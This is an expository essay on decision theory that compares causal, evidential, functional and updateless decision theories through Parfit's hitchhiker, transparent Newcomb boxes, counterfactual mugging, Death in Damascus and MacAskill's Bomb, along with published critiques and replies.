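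The tickle defense doesn't help Eve with the letter. Even if she knows her own desires perfectly, paying is still the only act compatible with a termite-free house. Jeffrey's requirement of ratifiability doesn't help either, since paying still looks best to her once she has decided to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares find that she refuses only if she gives paying a probability of zero, and so cannot consider it. She also can't object that her beliefs are false, as she could in the smoking problem. The correlation holds even if everybody follows EDT, because it comes from how the predictor chooses whom to write to.

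Eve still pays even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the predictor always knows about the termites but is wrong about the homeowner's choice 1% of the time. Among homeowners who receive the letter, those who pay have about a 0.01% chance of having termites, and those who refuse have a 50% chance. Eve therefore expects to lose about $1,100 by paying and $500,000 by refusing.

Eve's best reply is to point to the people who have received letters. Those who paid lost $1,000 each, while those who refused lost $1,000,000 each. One-boxers use the same kind of comparison when they ask why two-boxers aren't rich. But it leaves out homeowners with termites who would have paid, because they never get a letter. When they are included, the people who refuse are $990 better off on average. Eve may answer that she is not an average homeowner, since she has a letter and should use the information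 in it. But Carl uses that information too and still refuses. It leads an agent to pay only if she also treats her own act as evidence about the termites, which is the disputed part of EDT.

If Eve foresees the letter, she can also avoid the loss by choosing her response before it arrives. At that point her choice is no evidence about whether she has termites, so she prefers to refuse, and she would spend up to $990 to bind herself to refusing. If she has not committed in advance, she will pay, and by her theory she is right to. She could instead always evaluate her responses using her prior beliefs, or condition on the output of her function, as an evidential version of FDT would, but either change would mean giving up the formula that makes her pay.

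## Parfit's hitchhiker, the counterfactual mugging and what to do with observations

Fiona and Carl both refuse to pay the sender of the termite letter, although Carl conditions on having received it and Fiona does not. This difference in method leads them to choose differently when they can already see that they are safe, rich or unlucky. TDT, UDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem and about copies, but disagree about some of these cases.

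### The driver in the desert

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in a desert when a driver stops. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and give it to him. He can't enforce the agreement, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. For her, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

If Carl were the hitchhiker and reached the city, paying would cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing, so he would refuse. Eve would condition on already being in the city, where paying would only indicate that she ends up $1,000 poorer, so she would refuse too. Both could foresee this in the desert, so neither could sincerely promise to pay, and the driver would usually leave them there.

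| | Driver reads the hitchhiker correctly (99%) | Driver makes a mistake (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay on arrival | Gets the ride, loses $1,000 | Stays in the desert, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse on arrival | Stays in the desert, loses $1,000,000 | Gets the ride, loses nothing | $990,000 |

The driver doesn't have to be this perceptive. Someone who would pay loses less on average than someone who wouldn't, as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

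Fiona pays. In the city, she chooses what her decision function outputs for someone who has arrived there. The driver's judgment depends on that output, so paying and refusing give her the two averages in the table. She doesn't need to have made a resolution to pay while she was in the desert.

A follower of TDT also pays, even though she conditions on what she has seen. The driver's judgment and whether she got the ride are both downstream of her logical node, so she concludes that if her computation returned "refuse", she would still be in the desert.

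### Two transparent boxes

Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she forecasts that the player would take just box B after seeing both boxes full. Suppose the player sees the million.

Carl and Eve condition on seeing that box B is full. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so they take both. Because the predictor can foresee this, they will almost always find box B empty and leave with $1,000.

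Fiona's graph contains two variables for her decision function, one for its output when she sees a full box and one for its output when she sees an empty box. The forecast settles what she sees, so it also settles which variable controls her act. The lesion in the smoking problem had a similar role. When Fiona sees the million, she intervenes on the variable for a full box, but she does not condition on the box being full. Let *q* be the probability she gives to taking both boxes if she sees that box B is empty. Her two options are worth:

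- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

The terms with *q* cover the cases in which the predictor leaves box B empty. A player who sees that it is empty does better by taking both boxes, so *q* should be 1. The totals are then $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing is better by at least $979,010 for any value of *q*.

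Yudkowsky and Soares give the same calculation with two slips. They print the $10,010 as "$110,00", and they display a formula in which Fiona both intervenes on her function *and* conditions on seeing a full box. Conditioning would exclude the cases with an empty box, so she would get Carl's two figures and take both boxes. Their arithmetic instead follows their general formula for FDT, which does not condition on the observation. The second slip is more serious because that condition alone determines whether she takes one box or two here.

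Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the transparent boxes and the hitchhiker are the same problem. Adding $1,001,000 to the hitchhiker's averages gives those for the transparent boxes, turning a loss of $10,990 into a gain of $990,010 and a loss of $990,000 into a gain of $11,000. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is because of how the stories are told, since one features a death and the other features money in plain sight. They also mention that refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. But a person who pays out of gratitude and takes both boxes need not be inconsistent. If she values keeping faith with the driver, that belongs in her utilities, and with such utilities even Carl might pay.

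Schwarz objects that Fiona can see the million and yet treats it as irrelevant. She is certain the money is there, whereas in the ordinary problem she was only 99% sure, so she knowingly gives up $1,000. Her reason is that what she sees depends on the output of her function, so she cannot suppose a different output while holding what she sees fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this looks strange. They defend it mainly by its results, and by noting that Carl and Eve would bind themselves to do the same if they had advance warning.

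### A coin that has already landed

The player's observation depends on her own function in the transparent problem, but only on a coin toss in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, LessWrong's usual name for a reliable and honest predictor, tells the player that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 after tails.

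Before the toss, an agent who would pay can expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and one who would refuse can expect nothing. Paying remains the better rule as long as Omega's forecasts are right more than 50.5% of the time. But the agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, so she cannot commit beforehand. Nesov also stipulates that she will never meet Omega again and that no appreciable share of parallel worlds saw the coin come up heads, so paying would cost her $100 with no $10,000 anywhere to offset it.

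TDT as Yudkowsky first stated it leads the agent to refuse. She has observed tails, and the coin is not downstream of her computation, so it stays at tails when she intervenes on her logical node, unlike the driver's judgment, which changed with the node. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing $0. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls TDT's answer undefined, presumably because Yudkowsky never published an exact algorithm, but the procedure he described in words leads to refusal. The same entry reports his view that the agent should pay if Omega's offer recurs, to improve her chances in later rounds. A causal theorist can agree with that, but Nesov's stipulation rules out repeated offers.

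A follower of UDT pays, and *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) explains why. Her decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, the two have equal weight, and learning that she is in the tails world does not change those weights. She therefore compares an expected $4,950 for paying with $0 for refusing, as she would have before the toss.

The 2017 paper doesn't include the mugging among its nine numbered dilemmas, but the FDT formula implies an answer. On hearing that the coin came up tails, Fiona intervenes on her function's output for that observation. She doesn't condition on tails, so her beliefs *P* still give heads a 50% chance, and Omega's payment after heads depends on the output she is setting. She calculates the same expected gain of $4,950 and pays. This holds only if *P* represents her beliefs from before she learned the result. If *P* already includes tails,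 she refuses, like a follower of TDT.

Most people feel that paying is absurd, and Nesov does not deny it. Readers who replied to his post suggested several ways to resist the feeling. One asked people to imagine the opposite result, in which Omega apologizes and says it would have given them $10,000 but predicted they would refuse to pay. Anyone in that position would wish to have been a payer. Another reader gave a more familiar case. Two lottery tickets remain, one of which must win $10,000. A neighbor called Bob buys one for $100 on behalf of a friend who isn't home, and it loses. It seems fair for the friend to repay him, but she also wants to protect their friendship and encourage her neighbors to keep doing such favors. If we remove those reasons, as Nesov does, the case for repaying Bob is no stronger than the case for paying Omega.

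An opposing reply introduces "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. With Nesov's payoffs, paying Omega is the better rule only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead is below about 33%. A follower of UDT can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega has turned up and No-mega has not, because she does not update on who turned up. She has to claim that No-mega was much less likely than Omega to begin with. That is plausible, but her answer then depends on how likely she thought various strange predictors were before she had evidence of any of them.

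### A coin made of arithmetic

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), which addresses readers who would pay, asks where the 50% in the calculation comes from. For a coin, it is the chance of heads before the toss. But people can be just as unsure about facts that don't depend on chance, such as the millionth digit of pi. Suppose Omega calculates that digit instead of tossing a coin. If it is even, Omega rewards those who would have paid had it been odd. Omega tells the agent that the digit is odd and asks for $100.

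Followers of UDT disagree about whether to pay in this version. Those who would pay argue that nothing important has changed. Before the agent knew the digit, she thought even and odd equally likely, so by her own estimate being disposed to pay was worth $4,950. They add that someone who was equally ignorant of the digit and was building a machine to face Omega would build one that pays.

Those who would refuse answer that the coin could have landed heads, whereas the digit could not have been even. They sometimes describe the mugging as a bargain between the agent who loses and the agent who wins. With a coin, the two agents see different results, so the terms can't depend on what either one sees. But both can calculate a digit of pi, and they will get the same answer if they calculate correctly. They can use that answer when they settle the terms, so the agent who loses has no reason to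 hand over $100 for the sake of a world that arithmetic rules out.

The disagreement is over how much of what she knows an updateless agent should ignore. If she ignores the results of all her calculations, she can't work out what Omega will do, or even what her options are worth. If she uses them all, she knows the digit and refuses to pay. She needs a starting point that includes some results but not others, and neither updateless decision theory nor the formula for FDT specifies one. In FDT, Fiona's beliefs *P* include probabilities for the outputs of functions, such as the sum 6288 + 1048. If she treats the result of a long calculation as a new observation *x*, *P* stays the same and she pays. If she treats it as a correction to *P*, she refuses.

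### Acts and policies

Fiona's formula sets one output at a time, for the observation she has actually made. Wei Dai, who invented UDT, found that this can fail even when everyone involved is a copy with the same aims. In his example, Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each learns her own number and must choose A or B without communicating. They get $10 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

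Copy 1 has to decide what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry both options are worth $10, and she may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way, also finds a tie, and also chooses A. They get nothing, although two people who had agreed on a plan could easily have made different choices.

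Dai's repair, which he called UDT1.1, is to choose a policy instead of an act. A policy assigns an act to every possible observation, and here there are four:

| Act if numbered 1 | Act if numbered 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Each copy finds the best policy without using her own number, then applies that policy to her number. Two policies tie for best at $10. Since the copies are identical, they break the tie in the same way. If they settle on the policy in the third row, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

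McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as a formula. For each policy *f*, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*),

where *E* runs over the possible histories of the world, M(*f*, *E*) is the weight she gives to *E* if she implements *f*, and U(*E*) is its utility. She finds the policy *f** with the highest total and, on receiving the observation *X*, performs the act *f**(*X*). The calculation does not depend on *X*, so she can do it once and remember the result. As McAllister notes, Dai left open how the agent arrives at the weights. The original UDT could therefore solve the problem of the numbered copies by luck, if copy 1's weights treated copy 2 as certain to choose B and copy 2's weights treated copy 1 as certain to choose A. Nothing in the theory ensures this.

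Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing policies. An updating agent can't always follow the best policy, but an agent who chooses policies can always pick the one that responds to each observation as an updating agent would, so she never does worse, judged by her initial beliefs. Someone who has just lost Omega's coin toss can object that she no longer holds those beliefs.

According to Soares and Fallenstein, UDT rests on two ideas. One is policy selection, and the other, which UDT shares with TDT, is that an agent should choose the output of her algorithm. An agent can adopt either without the other. A causal theorist who chose policies would pay the driver if she adopted her policy before meeting him, but she would still defect against her twin.

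Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too prefer a version of FDT that selects a policy, in which the agent intervenes on the function as a whole and then applies the best policy to what she has observed. They used the simpler formula for single acts because, as far as they could tell, the difference matters only when several agents are involved. It doesn't affect any of their own examples. In the transparent Newcomb problem, for instance, setting *q* to 1 or 0 in Fiona's two sums gives the values of all four policies, and the best is to take box B alone if it is full and both boxes if it is empty.

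### A thousand agents and one volunteer

*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026), posted on LessWrong in November 2026, describes a larger version of Dai's problem. In it, 1,000 agents run the same deterministic decision procedure and cannot communicate. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, each agent who did not volunteer receives $1,000,000, and the volunteers receive nothing.

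If the agents all have the same information, they will all act alike, so either everybody volunteers and loses $1 or nobody does and everyone gets $0. They are better off not volunteering, as followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all agree.

Randomness would help. If each agent has a private source of it and volunteers with probability *v*, each can expect

(1 − *v*) × [1 − (1 − *v*)⁹⁹⁹] × $1,000,000 − *v* × $1.

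Each agent's expected payoff is highest, at about $992,000, when *v* is about 0.7%. On average, about seven agents then volunteer, though one would be enough, and there is still a 0.1% chance that nobody does.

Now suppose that each agent has a serial number from 1 to 1,000, and everybody knows this. The numbers don't affect the payoffs, but a policy can refer to them. The policy "volunteer if you are number 1, and otherwise don't" brings 999 agents $1,000,000 each and costs the remaining agent $1, an average of about $999,000. Agents who choose policies will adopt this one, or the same one with another number. Followers of CDT and EDT still won't volunteer, because each knows her own number and can only lose $1 by volunteering.

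The version of FDT that chooses single acts is harder to assess. loops believes that agents who follow it would never volunteer, but finds the matter unclear. The answer depends on whether the agent's beliefs leave her own number open, as Fiona's beliefs left open the contents of the transparent box. If they don't, volunteering only costs her $1. If they do, and she expects no other number to volunteer, then an agent with number 7 will reason that setting the output for 7 to "volunteer" costs her $1 in one case out of 1,000 and brings her $1,000,000 in the rest, so she will volunteer. But agents with the other numbers will reason the same way about their own, so all 1,000 volunteer and everybody loses $1.

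Choosing a policy solves this only if everyone chooses the same policy. There are 1,000 equally good ones, one for each possible volunteer, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how to choose among them. Identical agents will pick the same one whatever their rule for breaking ties, but agents who differ only in that rule may not. If number 1's rule favors the highest number and number 1,000's rule favors the lowest, each expects the other to volunteer. If the remaining agents also expect one of these two to do it, nobody gets anything. So agents who accept the same theory and have the same aims can still lose almost $1,000,000 each over a detail that none of them cares about. In a comment, the LessWrong user Gurkenglas questioned whether a good decision theory should make arbitrary choices like this rather than toss a coin. Tossing private coins is safer for agents who aren't sure they break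 ties alike, but it costs identical agents about $6,900 each.

The designated volunteer is in much the same position as the person whom Omega asks for $100. She volunteers because that policy was best before she knew her number. As loops points out, someone who already knows her number may not want to adopt FDT, in case the tie goes against her. A causal theorist has the same reason not to convert after Omega's coin has landed.

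### The three theories compared

TDT, UDT and FDT are all "logical decision theories", a term both Dai and Arbital use. They differ in how they treat observations and how they work out the consequences of a choice. TDT and FDT work out consequences by intervening on a graph. According to the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, UDT treats consequences more as EDT does.

| | TDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
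| What the agent chooses | The output of her present computation | An act in the original version, a policy in UDT1.1 | An act in the published formula, a policy in the version its authors prefer |
| What she does with observations | Conditions her beliefs on them | Keeps her prior beliefs and uses observations only to look up her act | Keeps her prior beliefs and uses observations to pick the variable she sets |
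| How she works out consequences | Intervention on a logical node | Her own estimate of what the choice implies, with no graph | Intervention on *F*, in a graph that someone supplies |
| Pays the driver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pays Omega after tails | No | Yes | Yes, if *P* predates the toss |
| Dai's numbered copies | May fail | Succeeds with UDT1.1 | Succeeds if she chooses a policy |

Dai no longer regards the updateless approach as a clear advance. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of thought as a source of new puzzles instead of presenting FDT as progress. He soon added that this was probably unfair, because he had reviewed drafts of MIRI's papers without objecting.

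One of Dai's puzzles concerns *indexical* values, which are values about oneself or one's own place in the world, such as wanting money for *me* and not for my copy. An agent who expects Omega to copy and number her wants all the copies to cooperate, but once she is number 7, she may care only about number 7. UDT avoids this conflict by assigning utilities to whole histories of the world, which leaves no room for indexical values. But people seem to have them, and Dai does not know how a theory for people should handle them.

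He also lists the problem behind the arithmetic coin, since the obvious ways of ignoring one's own calculations don't seem to work. Another difficulty is that UDT assumes an agent can read her own source code and treat her connection to other agents as a mathematical question, which no human can do. Dai wrote that he was not sure UDT was even on the right track.

In the discussion that followed, one researcher took Dai to be suggesting that UDT might have been a wrong turn entirely. Dai said this was slightly too strong but basically correct. The researcher disagreed, arguing that no existing formal version of UDT is right but that later work on learning agents supports its verdicts in many cases. Dai was not persuaded, because in his experience new problems usually appear when an approach to a philosophical problem seems close to a final answer.

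## Death in Damascus, the Bomb and the case for functional decision theory

The main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. In Newcomb's problem, Fiona usually collects $1,000,000 while Carl usually leaves with $1,000. In the desert, Fiona usually gets her ride out while Carl usually dies. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrational people. That answer is weak when nobody is offering rewards, so the argument is strongest in a problem where the agent will die whatever she does.

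### Death in Damascus

In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem in 1978. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death works from an appointment book, which he fills in by perfectly predicting where each person will be. Anyone who is somewhere else that day survives. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000.

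Fiona's graph has an arrow from *F* to her own journey and another to the entry in Death's book. She stays, because she dies in Damascus if *F* is "stay", and she dies in Aleppo after also spending $1,000 if *F* is "flee".

Carl holds Death's location fixed. Let *d* be the probability he gives to staying in Damascus. He knows that Death predicts him perfectly, so *d* is also the probability he gives to Death being in Damascus. His options are worth:

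- Stay: (1 − *d*) × $1,000,000
- Flee: *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If Carl is 90% sure he will stay, staying is worth $100,000 to him and fleeing is worth $899,000, so he wants to flee. Noticing this makes him more confident that he will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. But if he becomes 90% sure he will flee, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000, so he wants to stay.

Joyce proposed that an agent in this position should revise his beliefs gradually until neither option looks better. Setting the two values equal gives 2,000,000 × *d* = 1,001,000, so *d* is 50.05%. Carl ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay, and he values each option at $499,500. Levinstein and Soares assume that he then chooses with a mental coin weighted to match. He can't foresee how it will land, but Death can. Carl dies in either case, and just under half the time he also spends $1,000 on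 fleeing.

The wasted money is a weak objection to CDT. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce permits any choice once the agent's beliefs have settled, so Carl may stay. Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT determines only what the agent should believe at that point, not what he should do.

### The coin and the mountain

The philosopher Arif Ahmed found a more serious problem. A stranger offers to sell Carl a truly random coin for $1. If Carl uses it to choose his city, Death can foresee that he will buy the coin but not how it will land, so Carl has an even chance of living.

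Carl refuses the coin. It would send him to each city half the time, so he values it at the average of staying and fleeing, minus $1. An average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so one of the cities always looks better to him than the coin, whatever *d* is. At the balance point, he values the coin at $499,499 and each city at $499,500. (The 2017 paper prints $500,500 where its formula gives $499,500.)

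Carl's figure for the coin is correct, because he would live half the time, pay to flee half the time, and always pay the $1. His figures for the two cities are strange, because he believes that he will die in whichever one he chooses. Fiona values staying at $0 and the coin at $499,499, so she buys the coin.

Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even a committed causal theorist would refuse the coin. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists don't agree that their theory goes wrong here. Sjölander objects that Levinstein and Soares declare CDT mistaken about Death in Damascus without defining what it means for a theory to do well. The evidence from the coin is therefore an intuition, though people on both sides of Newcomb's problem may share it.

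Some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so Levinstein and Soares devised a case in which the best act is causally dominated. In it, life is worth $1,000 and traveling to Aleppo is free. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets a talk with the gods worth $1,501. Death again predicts perfectly where the agent will be.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
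|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Each city beats the mountain in every column, so any causal theorist who avoids dominated acts will choose a city and die there with nothing. Levinstein and Soares name only Spohn's unusual version of CDT as a possible exception. Fiona climbs the mountain and gets $500, because her choice and Death's destination both depend on *F*.

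A committed two-boxer may not be troubled by this, because she already accepts that a dominated act can be the one that leaves people richer. The case adds something for everyone else, because Carl gives up $500 for the sake of survival even though he knows he won't survive.

Eve also stays in Damascus, buys the coin and climbs the mountain. These problems therefore count against CDT but don't favor FDT over EDT. The case against EDT still depends on problems like the termite letter.

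Applying FDT also requires deciding what depends on *F*, which isn't always as clear as it is with Death. In a problem by the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live with them than die. Levinstein and Soares argue that a psychopath just is someone who would do such things, so being one depends on the output of the agent's function, and Fiona doesn't press. If psychopathy were more like the smoking lesion, she would draw no arrow from *F* to psychopathy, so she would judge the risk by how common psychopaths are and might press.

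### Four arguments for the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares give their general case while defending Fiona's choice to take only box B, which is transparent, when she can see that it is full. One of their arguments is that Fiona gets more utility, because she almost always finds box B full while Carl and Eve almost always find it empty. They say anyone would be pleased to learn that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They add that it would be odd if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks in case their children learned the correct theory and did worse.

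Another argument is based on precommitment. Carl and Eve would both bind themselves to take one box if they had advance warning. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had. Binding takes foresight and may cost money, and Fiona does not need it. A causal theorist can answer that only the binding would change the forecast, so approving of it does not commit her to taking one box when she is not bound.

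Their argument from the value of information is aimed at EDT. Economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off. Eve expects to be worse off if she looks into the transparent boxes, because she will then take both and can expect $11,000. If she wears a blindfold and the predictor takes that into account, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and can expect $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Fiona would pay nothing, since she takes one box either way. An evidential theorist can reply that the economists' rule assumes nobody else reacts to what the agent will do with the information, and here the predictor does.

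They also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. CDT fails this test. If Carl could rewrite his own reasoning, he would make himself take one box against any predictor who examines him from then on, but still take both boxes against a predictor who has already examined him. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that rational agents can show this kind of inconsistency over time. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that advises people to abandon it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct one, and they know of no fair problem in which Fiona would want to change. But self-endorsement can't be sufficient, since a rule that told people to keep following it no matter what would also pass.

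Yudkowsky and Soares think the arguments about precommitment and information get their force from the argument from utility. They would recommend commitments and blindfolds if agents needed them to get more utility. The case for FDT therefore depends on what counts as getting more utility, and in which problems.

### Fair problems

No theory gets the most utility in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule of choosing the alphabetically first act, which usually works badly but works very well if a predictor pays people for following it. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's predictor likewise pays people for following EDT or FDT.

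Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays people for what they will do, regardless of how they decide. In their informal sense, a problem is *fair* if the agent is not mistaken about her situation and what she gets depends only on her behavior in it. Newcomb's problem is fair. A problem is unfair if a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or pays people for what they would do in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all fair problems, and say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair one in which it does worse.

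They admit that they cannot define fairness formally, and they give an example. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, but Carl and Eve may win. The punishment depends only on what the player does, so the game seems to meet the definition, yet it is plainly rigged against her. One could compare Fiona's result with Carl's result in a game against a copy of *Carl*, but nobody knows how to do this for problems in general.

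Schwarz finds the phrase "depends only on her behavior" ambiguous. If it means that behavior is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what would happen if she behaved differently, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz sees a reading under which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks FDT's defenders have tailored that reading to the theory. The claim that FDT wins all fair problems is therefore hard to test, since its defenders may call any problem that FDT loses unfair.

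### The Bomb

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Will MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent to see which box she would choose. The predictor put a bomb in the left box if the simulation chose the right one, and put nothing there if it chose the left. The predictor left a note saying that she predicted "right" and therefore planted the bomb.

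The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. The agent is also the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect, and nobody will ever predict her again.

Carl and Eve pay the $100. Fiona chooses what her decision function outputs for someone who sees the bomb. Let *L* be the loss, in dollars, from burning to death.

- Left: the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the left box empty, so Fiona loses nothing. Once in 10²⁴ cases she burns. Her expected loss is *L* / 10²⁴.
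- Right: the predictor almost always foresees this and plants the bomb, so Fiona pays. Her expected loss is almost exactly $100.

If Fiona's life is worth $1,000,000, as in the earlier problems, the left box has an expected loss of 10⁻¹⁸ dollars, so she takes it even though she can see the bomb. At this error rate, she would switch to the right box only if *L* were above 100 × 10²⁴, or 10²⁶ dollars. With her life still worth $1,000,000, she would pay the $100 if the predictor erred more than about once in 10,000 cases.

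MacAskill thinks this recommendation is worse than any that CDT or EDT makes. It violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring should take whichever act gives her the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect this principle, since the agent has no probabilities to weigh.

Several readers answered that the hitchhiker also breaks Guaranteed Payoffs if she pays the driver, since she is certain that she has reached the city and that paying will only cost her $1,000. So anyone who thinks it rational for her to pay can't use the principle against FDT, unless she pays for some further reason, such as gratitude. The Bomb is still a harder case to accept, because the hitchhiker has already received her life in exchange for the money, whereas the agent who burns gets nothing.

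### How the proponents reply

Some of FDT's defenders accept the verdict. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, compares MacAskill to a gambler who takes a bet with overwhelmingly good odds and calls it irrational once he has lost. Among 10²⁴ agents disposed to take the left box, on average one burns and the rest save $100. An employee of MIRI compared the objection to calling air passengers foolish because their plane crashed. But passengers don't know when they board that the plane will crash, while the agent knows that the left box will kill her. The comparison works only for someone who already believes that the earlier odds should guide the later act. Yudkowsky and Soares do believe this, and wrote in 2017 that Fiona chooses by her hypotheticals even if she then does badly in the world she actually observes.

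Other readers objected that the problem is incomplete, because MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty left box, it will take that box because doing so is free, and the predictor will plant a bomb only by mistake. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has erred. Her response to the bomb didn't influence the prediction, so FDT recommends paying the $100, and the theories agree.

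Suppose instead that the simulation sees a bomb, so the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. One reader concluded that she should take the left box because she is almost certainly the simulation. The same reader would take the right box if the predictor had made her forecast without simulating anyone and the agent knew the forecast. Demski's argument uses only the predictor's record, so it favors the left box however the predictor makes her forecasts, provided that they depend on what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. Defenders who choose the left box can therefore disagree about why, and about what to do when there is no simulation.

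In a further reply, a reader conceded that the example succeeds against people, but not against every kind of agent. A selfish person might reason that if she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice can't hurt her. If she is real, the left box will burn her, so she should take the right box. UDT can't reproduce this reasoning because it leaves no room for indexical values. The reader considered this a real problem for a theory of human choice, but not for designing AI systems, which need not be selfish.

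Someone else suggested a repair in which a person who sees the bomb adopts UDT from then on, with a utility function that counts only the copies in her position. She would then take the right box. But her values would no longer be selfish in the original sense, and the repair works only because she adopts UDT after seeing the bomb.

One commenter attributed people's reaction to the horror of the example, since people reason badly about tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Fiona would then knowingly pay $1,000 to avoid paying $100. That still looks like a mistake, so horror can't fully explain the reaction.

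### The father who may have followed the same theory

Schwarz offered a counterexample in 2018 that involves no predictor. A man deciding whether to have children is sure that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. The man would much rather live miserably than never have existed.

Suppose a good life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 60 and nonexistence 0. Let *r* be the probability that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the man follows FDT, he calculates:

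- Have children: 60
- Don't have children: (1 − *r*) × 100 + *r* × 0

If *r* is above 40%, he has children and is miserable. A follower of CDT knows that nothing he does now can change the fact that he exists, so he chooses to have no children and enjoys a life worth 100.

A reader of Schwarz's post argued that the case is impossible. The father would have had the same reason to have children only if his existence had depended on the same choice by his own father, and so on back forever. If the chain stops anywhere, the ancestor at that point faced a different problem. Schwarz replied that he never said the father faced the same choice, only that the son had reason to believe it. He added that CDT and EDT can handle such a belief without paradox.

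Another reader complained that the comparison is lopsided, because a causal theorist chooses between a good life and a bad one, while a follower of FDT chooses between a bad life and none. I think this is partly right. The causal theorist gets his good life only because his father didn't reason as he does. If sons always inherited their fathers' theories, causal theorists in this situation would have no sons. Schwarz keeps the father's theory the same and changes only the son's, as a causal theorist would. If both theories change together, FDT does better.

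### Before or after the observation

MacAskill found that Yudkowsky and Soares describe success in different ways. Sometimes they mean the average result for people who face a problem repeatedly, and sometimes the expected result, without specifying when the expectation is taken. He thinks they most often mean the utility that agents collect over a lifetime of using a theory.

MacAskill objects that this changes the subject. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb, such as not moving the queen too early. CDT and EDT are meant to be standards for judging acts, while a claim about which theory is best to use is closer to a claim about rules of thumb. Which theory is best to use depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope that her daughter followed a different theory. MacAskill prefers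 to apply CDT separately to everything, including acts and kinds of person, so defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be.

Demski defined success more exactly, as the highest expected utility according to the problem's prior probabilities. MacAskill thought this led to absurdities. Suppose a woman initially believes that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and discovers that she prefers hummus. He argued that Demski's definition would judge her choice by her earlier beliefs, so she should still choose avocado.

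Demski's reply is convincing here. The agent uses its prior to evaluate policies, and "choose whichever I turn out to like" has a higher prior value than "always choose avocado". For sandwiches, this gives the same result as updating on the taste. The results differ only when the policy affects what the agent is likely to observe, as with the transparent boxes and the Bomb.

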